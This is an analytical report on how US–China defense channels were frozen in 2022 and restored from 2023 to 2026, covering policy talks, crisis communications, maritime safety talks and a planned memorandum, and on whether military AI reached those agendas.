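# US–China defense channels since 2023 and whether AI reached their agendas

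## How the military channels were cut in 2022 and restored in 2023

The US and Chinese armed forces and defense ministries keep in regular contact through a few channels: yearly policy talks between officials, reviews by officers of the safety of encounters at sea and in the air, and meetings or phone calls between ministers and senior commanders. Their main purpose is to keep an accident or misunderstanding from escalating into a fight. China broke off most of these contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore them on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California.

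At the same summit, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence. Both militaries are building AI into their forces, so their officers would have reason to discuss it too. It is hard to establish whether they have, because neither side publishes much about what happens in their meetings.

### The channels before the cut

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement is the oldest channel still in use. Defense Secretary William Cohen and China's defense minister, Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Under the agreement, officers from Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for the region, meet officers from the navy and air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) said the aims were to promote safe practices, avoid accidents and settle how ships and aircraft communicate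 when they encounter each other.

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks have a broader agenda. A US deputy assistant secretary of defense meets a deputy director of the Office for International Military Cooperation. That office handles the PLA's foreign relations for the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. Washington and Beijing take turns hosting. The delegations usually settle the details of upcoming exchanges before discussing policy disputes, as an American official explained in Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024).

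Two other sets of talks were less firmly established. The Asia-Pacific Security Dialogue, one rank higher at assistant secretary level, had not met since the PLA postponed it indefinitely in 2020. That same year, the two sides created a Crisis Communications Working Group to improve how they prevented and managed crises. Both appear in the Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023), a yearly survey of China's military that Congress requires.

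The two governments set up the defense telephone link in 2008 for urgent conversations. It carries voice and video calls between the US defense secretary and the Chinese defense minister, and between the two countries' top uniformed officers. One side must request a call and the other may decline or not answer, so the link is less of a hotline than its name suggests. Theater commanders, the officers in charge of forces in a region, use the same link. Their calls connect the head of US Indo-Pacific Command with the head of one of the PLA's theater commands, such as the Southern Theater Command, which faces the South China Sea.

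These meetings are based on two memoranda from 2014. Under the memorandum on notifying major military activities, each side can brief the other on new strategies and policy papers. The memorandum on behavior in encounters covers how ships and aircraft should behave at close range, and the maritime talks review each year how well both militaries have followed it. The talks held in November 2024 included this review, according to *China Military Digest* (2024), a bulletin from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA.

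Diplomats from the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry hold the arms control consultations, which cover nuclear weapons, space and non-proliferation. The November 2023 meeting was the first since 2018.

China's 2022 decision had precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* reports that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, NATO's mistaken bombing of a Chinese embassy in 1999, and the 2001 collision of a US EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese aircraft had also damaged military ties. Congress has overseen dealings with the PLA through laws including the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000.

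### What China cancelled in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight responses to Pelosi's visit in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The ministry said it was "canceling" three military exchanges: the theater commanders' talk, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. It was also "suspending" work on five civilian issues: repatriating illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change.

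The military half of the list is less sweeping than it looks. *ITOW* (2022), a translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, gives the theater item as "the phone call" between the two sides' leaders and the policy item as a working meeting of the defense ministries. On that reading, Beijing cancelled particular events. The ministry also did not announce that China was leaving the 1998 agreement. Leaving requires three months' written notice, according to the closing articles reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). The Pentagon nonetheless held that cancelling the meetings violated the agreement.

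The two militaries were already talking little before the 2022 cuts. Their last policy talks were in September 2021, and the last held in person were in January 2020, according to the Pentagon (2024). Indo-Pacific Command had scheduled a virtual round of maritime talks for December 2021. In July 2022, weeks before Pelosi landed in Taipei, the PLA canceled a call between the commander of its Southern Theater and the head of Indo-Pacific Command.

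The freeze went beyond the channels the Foreign Ministry had listed. The PLA also declined to convene the crisis communications group. In August 2022 it refused phone calls requested by Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top US military officer, and in December it refused the chairman again. Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman Wu Qian defended the cancellations in China Daily as "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and as a necessary warning.

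Beijing kept some military contacts in 2022 while dropping others, including those meant for a crisis. In September, China's defense attaché in Washington briefed the Pentagon on Beijing's new white paper on Taiwan. The Pentagon had requested the briefing under the 2014 notification memorandum, and in return it briefed the attaché on its National Defense Strategy and its annual China report. In November, Austin met the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia, on the sidelines of a gathering of Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners.

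### Why the ministers did not meet in 2023

Relations worsened in early February 2023, when a US fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Xi would not take a call from Biden afterward, according to *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (Gupta, 2024). A US defense official later cited the episode to The Washington Times (2024) as a recent example of China's long-standing habit of refusing calls when tension is high.

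Wei declined two requests from Austin for a call in the first half of the year. The United States had sanctioned his successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, when Li ran the PLA's equipment department. Beijing cited those sanctions when it refused Austin's proposals to engage with Li. It then removed Li in October 2023, probably over corruption, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2024). China had no defense minister when the presidents met at Woodside.

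The sanctions only partly explain China's refusals to talk, which had begun under Wei and extended well below the ministers. The PLA did not answer Indo-Pacific Command's requests for calls with three theater commanders, and China's defense attaché in Washington turned down repeated invitations from the Pentagon's China office. Some occasional contact continued. In April 2023, the PLA asked for American help in getting Chinese diplomats out of Khartoum, and the Pentagon supplied evacuation routes. In June, officials from both defense ministries attended a meeting of experts from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states in Cairo. In August, the Pentagon briefed the Chinese side on its cyber strategy.

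In its 2023 report, the Pentagon described China as using military channels to punish or reward the United States, instead of valuing them for the stability they bring. Isaac Kardon, a China scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar point in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan 2023), published the day after the summit. He wrote that Beijing withholds contacts to show displeasure and later trades their return as a concession. Chinese officials think the danger comes from US arms sales to Taiwan and US patrols near China's coast, and that talks that leave those alone don't address the cause. The timing favors the American account, since the contacts stopped over a political visit and resumed in the weeks around a summit. But the two accounts are compatible, because a government that thinks the other side's patrols are the problem has good reason to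 make talks about safer patrols conditional.

### The Woodside agreement, item by item

Six days before the summit, unnamed officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023) that the United States had raised military channels in nearly every conversation with Beijing and that the Chinese had been reluctant. They said Biden would "press assertively" but warned against expecting a long list of results.

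Each government then issued a readout, a short public summary of the meeting. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The two readouts agree on the main points but differ on minor ones.

| Item | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
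|---|---|---|
| High-level military communication | Resume | Resume, "on the basis of equality and respect" |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Resume | Resume, on the same basis |
| Maritime agreement meetings | Resume | Resume, on the same basis |
| Theater commander calls | "Resuming" | "Conduct" |
| AI | Government talks to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety | "Government talks on AI", alongside a counternarcotics working group |
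| Arms control and non-proliferation | In a closing list of working-level consultations | Absent |
| Crisis communications group | Absent | Absent |
| Asia-Pacific Security Dialogue | Absent | Absent |

The Chinese verb for the theater commanders' calls fits the record better than the American one, because the Pentagon's list for 2022 includes a cancelled call but no completed one. The absence of the crisis communications group matters more, because it was the forum closest to the problem Biden had complained of. Two months later, Gupta judged the group's future unclear. Kardon thought the package minimal because none of the channels was new and none could do much about deliberate escalation. Even so, the restart took most of a year. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April, and the theater commanders spoke that September. With that call, the Chinese state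 newspaper Global Times (2024) counted every mechanism agreed at the summit as restored.

Both texts treat AI separately from the military contacts. The White House text gives AI its own paragraph, after the one on military contacts. The Chinese readout mentions AI in the same sentence as counternarcotics and lists the military items in the next sentence. Biden also separated them in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), listing fentanyl first, military contacts "secondly", and a meeting of experts on AI risk and safety "thirdly".

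The two sides also described the AI talks differently. The American text said that advanced AI systems carry risks that governments should address. In the Chinese account, Xi grouped AI with climate change among the "emerging areas" where the two countries share interests. For cooperation in these areas, he named mechanisms in foreign policy, the economy, finance, commerce, agriculture "and other fields", but did not mention defense. Nothing in the official texts gave the PLA a role in the AI talks or put AI on the agenda of the military talks. Matt Sheehan, Kardon's colleague at Carnegie, expected rivalry over who would lead the AI talks for China, and the candidates he discussed were both civilian bodies, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

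### The AI pledge that did not come

Many readers had expected a pledge on military AI. On the Saturday before the summit, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Patrick, Magnier and Wang's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, which cited two unnamed sources and reported that the presidents were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, which would have brought military AI into the relationship at the presidential level.

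Others immediately doubted that there would be a pledge. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked" by one and had heard instead about a possible working group on AI. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* made a similar prediction. The US ambassador to APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum whose meeting had brought Xi to California, told reporters not to expect an AI "agreement". A journalist had asked on the White House's background call whether AI would come up, and an official had said only that it was "possible".

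Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) also gave several substantive reasons to doubt the report. China defines an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can shut off, so a ban using that definition would leave almost every real system untouched. The United States was promoting voluntary norms for military AI and resisting binding bans. It had just removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its political declaration on military AI because the passage was discouraging other governments from signing. Since that commitment had proved too difficult to include in a non-binding text among willing states, the United States was unlikely to settle it with China in an afternoon.

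The two presidents made no pledge. Neither readout links AI to weapons of any kind, and Biden did not link them at the podium either. The presidents did not issue a statement on human control of nuclear decisions until a year later, in Lima.

The newspaper's sources may still have been partly right. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. investingLive's *China's Xi says he has no plans of China military action* (2023), a set of brief notes, reports that a US official told reporters after the summit that AI "creates real risks" in military or nuclear operations. The notes are weak evidence, but the remark fits Glaser's account and suggests that American officials had military uses in mind when they proposed the talks. It does not show that China had agreed to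 discuss them. Gupta went further, writing that the new working group aimed to keep unsupervised AI out of the command of critical weapons, above all nuclear ones, but the official texts from Woodside contain no such aim.

### How to tell whether AI came up

The confusion over the pledge shows why it helps to fix a standard of evidence before going through the channels. Four grades cover the cases:

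- Named by both sides. Each government has stated, in a readout or another official account, that AI was scheduled or discussed in the channel.
- Named by one side. Only one government has stated it, and the other has been silent or has described the meeting differently.
- Proposed with no sign of discussion. An official has publicly suggested taking AI up in the channel, and there is no evidence that the other side did so.
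- No public trace. Neither government has connected AI with the channel at all.

A topic counts as on the agenda only at the two upper grades. Anonymous reports of upcoming events earn no grade by themselves, though they can show where to look. By this standard, AI was on the agenda of the Woodside summit, because both sides named it. The Woodside texts do not mention AI in connection with the military channels that the summit restored.

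An absence of that kind is weak evidence, because readouts are short and selective. Each government writes them for its own public and its allies, and includes what it wants them to know it raised. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) describes how the two governments reported the arms control consultations of 6 November 2023. The State Department stressed Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risk, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, among other subjects. A reader with only one of the statements would have a poor idea of what the diplomats covered. Both governments' readouts could easily omit a subject that took up ten minutes of a two-day meeting, or that both delegations preferred to keep quiet.

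Other records can fill some of the gaps. Background briefings are often more candid than readouts, as the official's remark on military AI at Woodside was. Congressional testimony can be even more useful, since members may ask directly whether a subject came up. A delegation's membership also hints at its agenda, because officers who plan naval patrols can speak with much more authority about ships passing too close than about the safety testing of AI models. The list published by the American Presidency Project (2023) includes China's finance and commerce ministers and several senior diplomats in Xi's party at Woodside, which gives some idea of the subjects Beijing had prepared.

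The Pentagon's annual China reports are particularly useful because they include the meetings that China refused as well as those that took place, but they are brief. The 2024 edition says a video call between the two top officers in December 2023 covered operational safety "along with regional and functional issues", which could mean almost anything. That edition's chapter on contacts does not mention AI. Neither does the equivalent section of the Pentagon's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025), which describes the talks as mainly about crisis communication, operational safety and making sure that American messages are clear to China.

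A subject's absence from the record is stronger evidence that it was not discussed when the absence extends across several years, two governments and different kinds of document. But a simple count of readouts overstates that evidence, because the same few offices write most of them, often from the previous year's wording. A subject that an office prefers to leave out will therefore be missing every time.

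## Policy talks and the crisis communications working group

The delegations use the Defense Policy Coordination Talks to plan most of the other military meetings, so if the two sides had wanted a session on AI, their officials would probably have arranged it there. The crisis communications working group has a narrower job, which is to discuss how the two militaries would reach each other in a crisis. In September 2026, the two sides agreed to conclude a memorandum on the same problem.

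### How the policy talks work

The talks began in 2005, according to *China, US restart key defense policy dialogues* (Jiang, 2024). By September 2021 the two sides had held 16 rounds, or almost one a year. The gaps between rounds since then have been 27, eight and 15 months, but officials and analysts still call the talks annual, as in the ICAS think-tank brief *Trump's return scrambles outlook*.

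The delegation leaders manage relations between the two militaries and do not command forces or develop weapons. Michael Chase, who led the American side in 2024 as deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, had studied China's military modernization at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A major general from the PLA's international office leads the Chinese delegation. Either could raise military AI as a policy question, but a detailed discussion would need specialists from both sides.

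The Pentagon said the talks were designed partly to set the agenda for exchanges during the rest of the calendar year. Hu Bo, who directs a center for maritime strategy at Peking University, described a broader role, telling Jiang, "All military exchanges between the two sides are communicated and coordinated through this mechanism". Hu also said the talks mainly carried out what the two countries' leaders and defense officials had already agreed. By his account, the delegations in January 2024 were carrying out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside, where they had left AI to separate talks.

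A specialized subject can also reach the talks through a smaller group that meets alongside them. *U.S., Chinese military officials meet for defense policy coordination talks* (Liang, 2018) reports on a round in Beijing where Brigadier General Roberta Shea led the American side. During the same visit, the delegations held the annual meeting of the working group responsible for their 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. A paper on military AI would suit a briefing under that memorandum, but there is no public sign that either side has offered one.

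### The two rounds of 2024

Chase hosted Major General Song Yanchao at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024 for the 17th round of the policy talks. The 18th round took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 September, and Major General Ye Jiang took Song's place. Chase was already in the city for the Xiangshan Forum, a yearly security conference that China hosts.

The U.S. Department of Defense published readouts of both rounds, *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) and *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). Jiang reported the Chinese defense ministry's January statement at some length. *China, US hold defense policy coordination talks*, from VOV World, part of Vietnam's state radio, relays the ministry's account of the September round in a single sentence.

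| Topic | US, January | China, January | US, September | China, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military relations | Keep lines open so that competition does not turn into conflict | Willing to develop "healthy and stable" relations; Washington should do more | Keep lines open; complete outstanding meetings by the end of the year | Relations between the militaries; the next stage of exchanges |
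| Taiwan | One China policy unchanged; peace and stability across the Strait | No compromise; stop arming Taiwan and oppose independence | Peace and stability across the Strait | Not named |
| South China Sea | Chinese harassment of Philippine vessels; freedom of navigation | Reduce US deployments and "provocative actions"; stop supporting certain countries | Chinese actions against Philippine operations; freedom of navigation | Not named |
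| Safety at sea and in the air | Operational safety; US forces will keep operating wherever the law allows | Recognize the root causes; restrain front-line troops | Not named | Not named |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia's war against Ukraine | Not named | Chinese support for Russia's defense industry | Not named |
| North Korea | Recent provocations | Not named | Continuing provocations | Not named |
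| Unspecified matters | None | "Core interests" and "international hot spot issues" | None | "Issues of common concern" |
| AI | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Both governments' accounts of the January talks mention Taiwan, the South China Sea and safety, but neither engaged with the other's position on any of them. On safety, for example, Chase reaffirmed that American ships and aircraft would keep operating near China, while the Chinese ministry treated their presence as the cause of the danger.

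The Chinese sentence from September is almost no evidence that AI went undiscussed, since "issues of common concern" could include AI or anything else. The American readouts are better evidence. They list subjects well outside the business of two Pacific militaries, such as Ukraine, so their drafters could easily have added a clause on AI. But apart from two general lines on what "the two sides discussed", they cover only what Chase said. If Song or Ye brought up a subject that Washington did not want to publicize, it would not appear in the readouts.

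### What officials said outside the readouts

American officials also briefed reporters on both rounds. Before the January talks, one welcomed the resumption and said more work was needed to return military communications to normal. Before the September round, another promised a candid discussion of American concerns and stressed that talking to China did not mean a softer policy (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Delegation to Hold Talks With Chinese Counterparts in Beijing*, 2024).

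The briefing after the September round is the most useful of these because it covered a subject missing from the Department's readout of the meeting. Clark (2024) reported in *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China* that the Americans had urged China to encourage stability and de-escalation in the Middle East. The readouts are therefore incomplete even about what the American side raised, but AI does not appear in the reports of the briefings either.

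Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, gave a franker account that December. The U.S. Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024) records his appearance with Chase at the Washington think tank. Asked about China's nuclear expansion, Chase said that Washington had urged Beijing to be more open and to hold more dialogue on nuclear issues, and that the Chinese had been "extremely reluctant". Ratner then said that Chase's team, the State Department and officials at the secretary's level had all tried to discuss China's military modernization and had met an "explicit refusal". Ratner added that the same was true in "some of the other emerging domains, space and cyber".

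Military AI is part of the modernization that the Chinese side would not discuss, so an American proposal to take it up in the policy talks would probably have failed too. But Ratner's answer is not evidence that the Pentagon made such a proposal. Asked about nuclear weapons, he went on to complain about space and cyber but did not mention AI, which would have been an obvious addition if the Chinese had just refused to discuss it. His answer therefore doesn't justify grading AI above "no public trace". It does suggest that the 2024 policy talks were a poor forum for any subject that touched on how the PLA was arming itself.

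### The December 2025 round and the wait for the next

The 19th round was the first of Donald Trump's second term. Alvaro Smith, Chase's successor, met Ye Jiang in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, six weeks after the two countries' defense chiefs met in Malaysia.

Unlike its predecessors, the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) does not mention Taiwan, the Philippines, Russia, North Korea or America's allies. Smith expressed support for a wider range of communications with the PLA to support "strategic stability" and help the two forces keep clear of each other and de-escalate in a crisis. Smith also called American interests in the region "significant, but also scoped and reasonable", and said the Department stood ready to defend them.

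The delegations may still have argued about Taiwan. The readout attributes every statement to Smith and doesn't include anything Ye said. At an embassy reception seven months later, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, still listed Taiwan among four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge. The message that the Pentagon wanted to publish, however, had clearly changed. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's China report to Congress that year, repeats the readout's wording on wider communications, strategic stability and de-escalation almost exactly and presents it as department policy. The readout is therefore better evidence of the administration's general position than of what the delegations discussed over the two days.

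"Strategic stability" is the phrase in the readout that comes closest to AI. It usually refers to a nuclear relationship in which neither side has much reason to strike first, and AI in nuclear command and control could upset such a relationship. An official could therefore have raised AI under that heading. But the phrase covers missile defense, warhead numbers and many other subjects, and the readout does not link it to any technology. The evidence for this round also comes only from Washington.

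There was no public sign of a 20th round of the policy talks by early December 2026. A mid-September Global Times editorial, *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), listed the year's military contacts, which included a maritime working group in May and a meeting between theater commanders in late August and early September, but no policy talks. It also said that the Pentagon's principal director for China was leading the American delegation to the Xiangshan Forum, which would allow "pragmatic policy-level discussions". That could mean a conversation on the sidelines of the forum, but not a round of the policy talks, which Chase, a more senior official, chaired after the forum in 2024. The 19th round took place in mid-December, so the next may simply be due.

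American officials have nonetheless described 2026 as a good year. Robson (2026), in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, quoted Smith telling guests at the Chinese Embassy in July that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". Smith credited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with repairing a "once broken" channel. A speech at an embassy party is unlikely to be a detached assessment, and the claim does not fit this channel very well. The channel had already resumed in 2024, with two rounds, and then went 15 months without one. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, suggested to Robson that Trump's toughness on trade had made room for military cooperation. That may help explain the warmer tone of 2026, but not the recovery itself, which began under Biden.

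The lack of a round of policy talks does not seem to have delayed the other meetings. Smith and Ye may have settled the 2026 calendar in December 2025, as the talks are meant to do, or Hu may have exaggerated the talks' role and the two sides can arrange exchanges by other means. If Hu was right, an AI exchange would have to go through the policy talks, so AI's absence from them would be stronger evidence that it was not discussed elsewhere. If other offices can set up meetings on their own, AI could have come up in another channel, and each one has to be checked separately.

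### The crisis communications working group

The working group is one level below the policy talks. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side at its latest meeting. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the PLA's international office, led the Chinese side. Both are country specialists, like their superiors in the policy talks.

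The group began in 2020, lapsed in the freeze of 2022 and was not mentioned in the Woodside texts. The first firm sign of its return came on 31 May 2024, when Austin met China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore. Afterward, the Pentagon said Austin had welcomed plans to convene a crisis communications group by the end of the year, according to AFP's *US welcomes plans for crisis-communications working group with China* (2024). In September, Chase pressed Ye to complete the year's "outstanding defense engagements", which probably included the group's meeting.

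China's defense ministry called the November 2026 meeting the group's fourth, but the dates of the second and third are uncertain. In May 2024 Austin was still describing the group's resumption as a plan, so it had evidently not resumed by then. If the plan held, the group met in the second half of 2024. Washington now calls the group annual, which would put another meeting in 2025. Together with the 2020 and 2026 meetings, that would make four in seven years. But the two sides could also have met a second time in 2021 or early 2022, before the freeze, and then only once between mid-2024 and late 2026. The group has also added "and Prevention" to its name since 2020, and China may not count the two versions as one body.

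The fourth meeting took place in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) carried the Department of War's release. According to the release, the two sides agreed that advancing practical communication measures to reduce risk was important. They also discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. The Department said it would continue discussing key defense issues with the PLA in the coming months.

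China's Ministry of National Defense gave its account on 13 November, ten days after the meeting ended, when a journalist asked about the American release. In *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), a statement in Chinese and English, the spokesman Chen Xi said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, strengthen communication, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Chen did not repeat the American points about additional channels or speed.

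The two versions are compatible, but they reflect different ideas of the group's work. The Pentagon treats crisis communication largely as a practical problem of lines and procedures. Chen presented the meeting as a way to carry out a political understanding between the presidents. That leaves Beijing free to slow the practical work whenever it thinks the understanding has weakened, as the 2022 freeze showed it could.

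Neither account mentions AI. The release does not define "additional channels", but the more ordinary reading is extra telephone or video links between military headquarters, which are the sort of thing the group exists to discuss. Carras and Wang may also have been discussing how to connect their militaries to the separate line for AI incidents that the two governments had agreed in September to set up. Officers could also prepare for a crisis involving AI without using the term. If an autonomous drone struck a ship, they would first need to know whom to call and whether that person would answer, as they would after any other collision.

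### The planned memorandum

In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. Before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) cited sources familiar with talks on improving the channels. After the visit, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the militaries would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible".

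A second report the same day, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), used the verb "conclude" instead of "sign". "Conclude" proved more accurate, because the two sides had no finished text to sign. They were still negotiating in mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Russian by Церковный (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. The newspaper's sources blamed the slow pace on disagreements inside the US administration and said the negotiators were aiming for the summit in Shenzhen that month. This account is secondhand and relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with the official record, as neither Chen on 13 November nor the American release on the working group mentioned the memorandum. By early December 2026 there was no public indication that the two sides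 had signed it.

Neither government has described the document's terms, and little is known about its content beyond the title. The keywords attached to the Russian article include direct lines between the two militaries and crisis communications in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. Keywords are weak evidence, but if these reflect the draft, it would deal with the places where American and Chinese forces meet most often. It would also have to involve the PLA's Southern and Eastern theater commands, which cover those waters. Neither government has said that the working group is drafting the document, but the shared title and the timing of the November meeting make it likely that the group has at least discussed it.

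The value of a new memorandum would depend on whether it improves communication in the hours after an incident. The 2014 memoranda cover the periods before and during an encounter, and officers at the maritime talks review incidents long afterward. In the hours between, the two sides have the defense telephone link, but either can decline a call. A useful text would name the officers who should speak after an incident, set a deadline for the other side to respond, and provide another channel if the first attempt failed. The American interest in "additional channels" and in speed suggests that the Pentagon wants such a text.

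Even a detailed memorandum of understanding might change less than its terms suggest. Such memorandums usually record a political commitment and create no legal duty, so a government that wished to show displeasure could still leave calls unanswered, and there are serious doubts about whether the PLA would answer in a crisis. But a signed commitment to respond within a set time could make silence harder to explain, because declining a call, which breaks no agreed procedure at present, would then break one.

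No public evidence connects the memorandum with AI. In Xinhua's list of the summit's results, the seventh of eight numbered items covers both the governments' new AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel. The memorandum appears after the list, in a closing paragraph that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemen in China. Beijing thus reported two agreements on emergency communication separately, one under AI and the other under military affairs.

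The separation leaves it unclear which line an officer should use to report a collision caused by a military drone running on AI software. The collision could count as an AI incident or as a military crisis, and neither government has published an answer.

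## Maritime and air safety talks and theater commander calls

The officers who meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement have more reason than the policy officials to discuss uncrewed craft, because their fleets and air forces encounter each other at close range. If a military drone hit a warship in the South China Sea, the case would eventually reach them. The theater commanders above them could discuss uncrewed craft with more authority, but they speak to each other far less often.

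### What happens at a maritime meeting

A working group of officers meets twice a year. The autumn meeting is held alongside an annual plenary, which more senior officers lead. Since the talks restarted in 2024, each country has hosted one working group meeting a year.

The Chinese navy's statement on the November 2025 session, carried in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), gives the fullest outline of the agenda. The delegations exchanged views on the situation at sea and in the air. They reviewed "typical cases" of encounters and evaluated how well the two forces had followed the 2014 rules of behavior. They also discussed how to make encounters safer and what the working group should take up in 2026.

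Neither government publishes the cases discussed at the safety talks. After the April 2024 meeting, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) said only that officials had reviewed "safety-related events over the last few years". Each delegation presumably brings its own cases, because the two sides complain about different things. Nothing in the readouts suggests that the officers jointly determine who was at fault.

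The plenary reviews the year's two working groups, assesses progress and discusses future meetings, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's (2024) readout of the November session. At that session, Major General Jay Bargeron, the command's director of strategic planning and policy, led the American side. His counterpart was Rear Admiral Wang Qiang, an assistant to the chief of staff at PLA Navy headquarters. Colonel Ian Francis had led the American delegation at the April working group. The American delegations also include representatives from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and, since late 2024, the Coast Guard.

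### The rules the officers apply

The rules of behavior are annexes to the 2014 memorandum on encounters. The annex on ships dates from November 2014, and the two sides added one on aircraft in September 2015. Neither creates a legal duty. Both draw on international texts. The ship annex relies in particular on the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which bind nearly all shipping, and the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 navies adopted in Qingdao in April 2014.

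The collision regulations determine which ship gives way. The code and the memorandum address the risk that a warship's ordinary maneuver can look like the start of an attack. Under both, ships should identify themselves, state their intentions and keep a safe distance, and should avoid actions such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other ship. Under the air annex, aircrew should keep a safe separation, communicate clearly by radio and refrain from rude language and gestures.

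These rules govern how ships and aircraft behave when they meet, not whether they should be there. An annual review of compliance can therefore address the typical American complaint, that a Chinese fighter flew too close. It can do little about the typical Chinese complaint, that an American reconnaissance plane was flying off China's coast, if the plane kept its distance and answered its radio.

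### Six sessions in under three years

The maritime and air safety talks resumed in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, in the first session since a virtual one in December 2021. CNN reported that eighteen officials attended from each side. Biden and Xi had discussed AI, among other subjects, by phone the day before the session opened, but there is no sign that the officials in Honolulu discussed it.

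| Session | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, 3–4 April 2024 | Safety events of recent years; the rules of behavior | The rules since 2021; opposes actions that harm its security "in the name of freedom of navigation" |
| Qingdao, 6–8 November 2024, with plenary | Encounters between the two forces; best safety practices | Carrying out what the presidents agreed |
| Shanghai, 2–3 April 2025 | Reducing unsafe actions by the PLA | The rules; ways to improve safety; US reconnaissance |
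| Honolulu, 18–20 November 2025, with plenary | Reducing the risk of unsafe encounters | Typical cases; the rules; topics for 2026; opposes close-in reconnaissance |
| Honolulu, 28–29 May 2026 | Reducing the risk of unsafe encounters | The rules since the 2025 meeting; opposes close-in reconnaissance |
| Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026, with plenary | None known | The rules over the past year; topics for 2027 |

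China's defense ministry confirmed the Qingdao meeting on 28 November, 20 days after it ended, when a journalist asked about foreign reports, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold annual conference of Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2024). Two years later, the Chinese side announced the Shanghai session on the day it closed.

The April 2025 session is the best evidence that the channel had become harder to disrupt. It was the first known formal contact between the two defense establishments since Trump's return to office, and it overlapped with large Chinese military drills around Taiwan, as The Japan Times (2025) noted. Beijing had cancelled the same meetings in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The cases differ somewhat, because in 2025 China chose the timing of its own drills and lost nothing by hosting the talks. The channel has yet to face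 another shock on the scale of Pelosi's visit.

The tone of that session was poor, at least in public. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described its purpose as reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by the Chinese navy and air force, implying that only China's forces needed to change. According to Tang's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*, the Chinese defense ministry pointed to reconnaissance by American ships and aircraft. By November the American wording had softened. The readout in Heraldez's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) refers to unsafe "encounters" without assigning blame.

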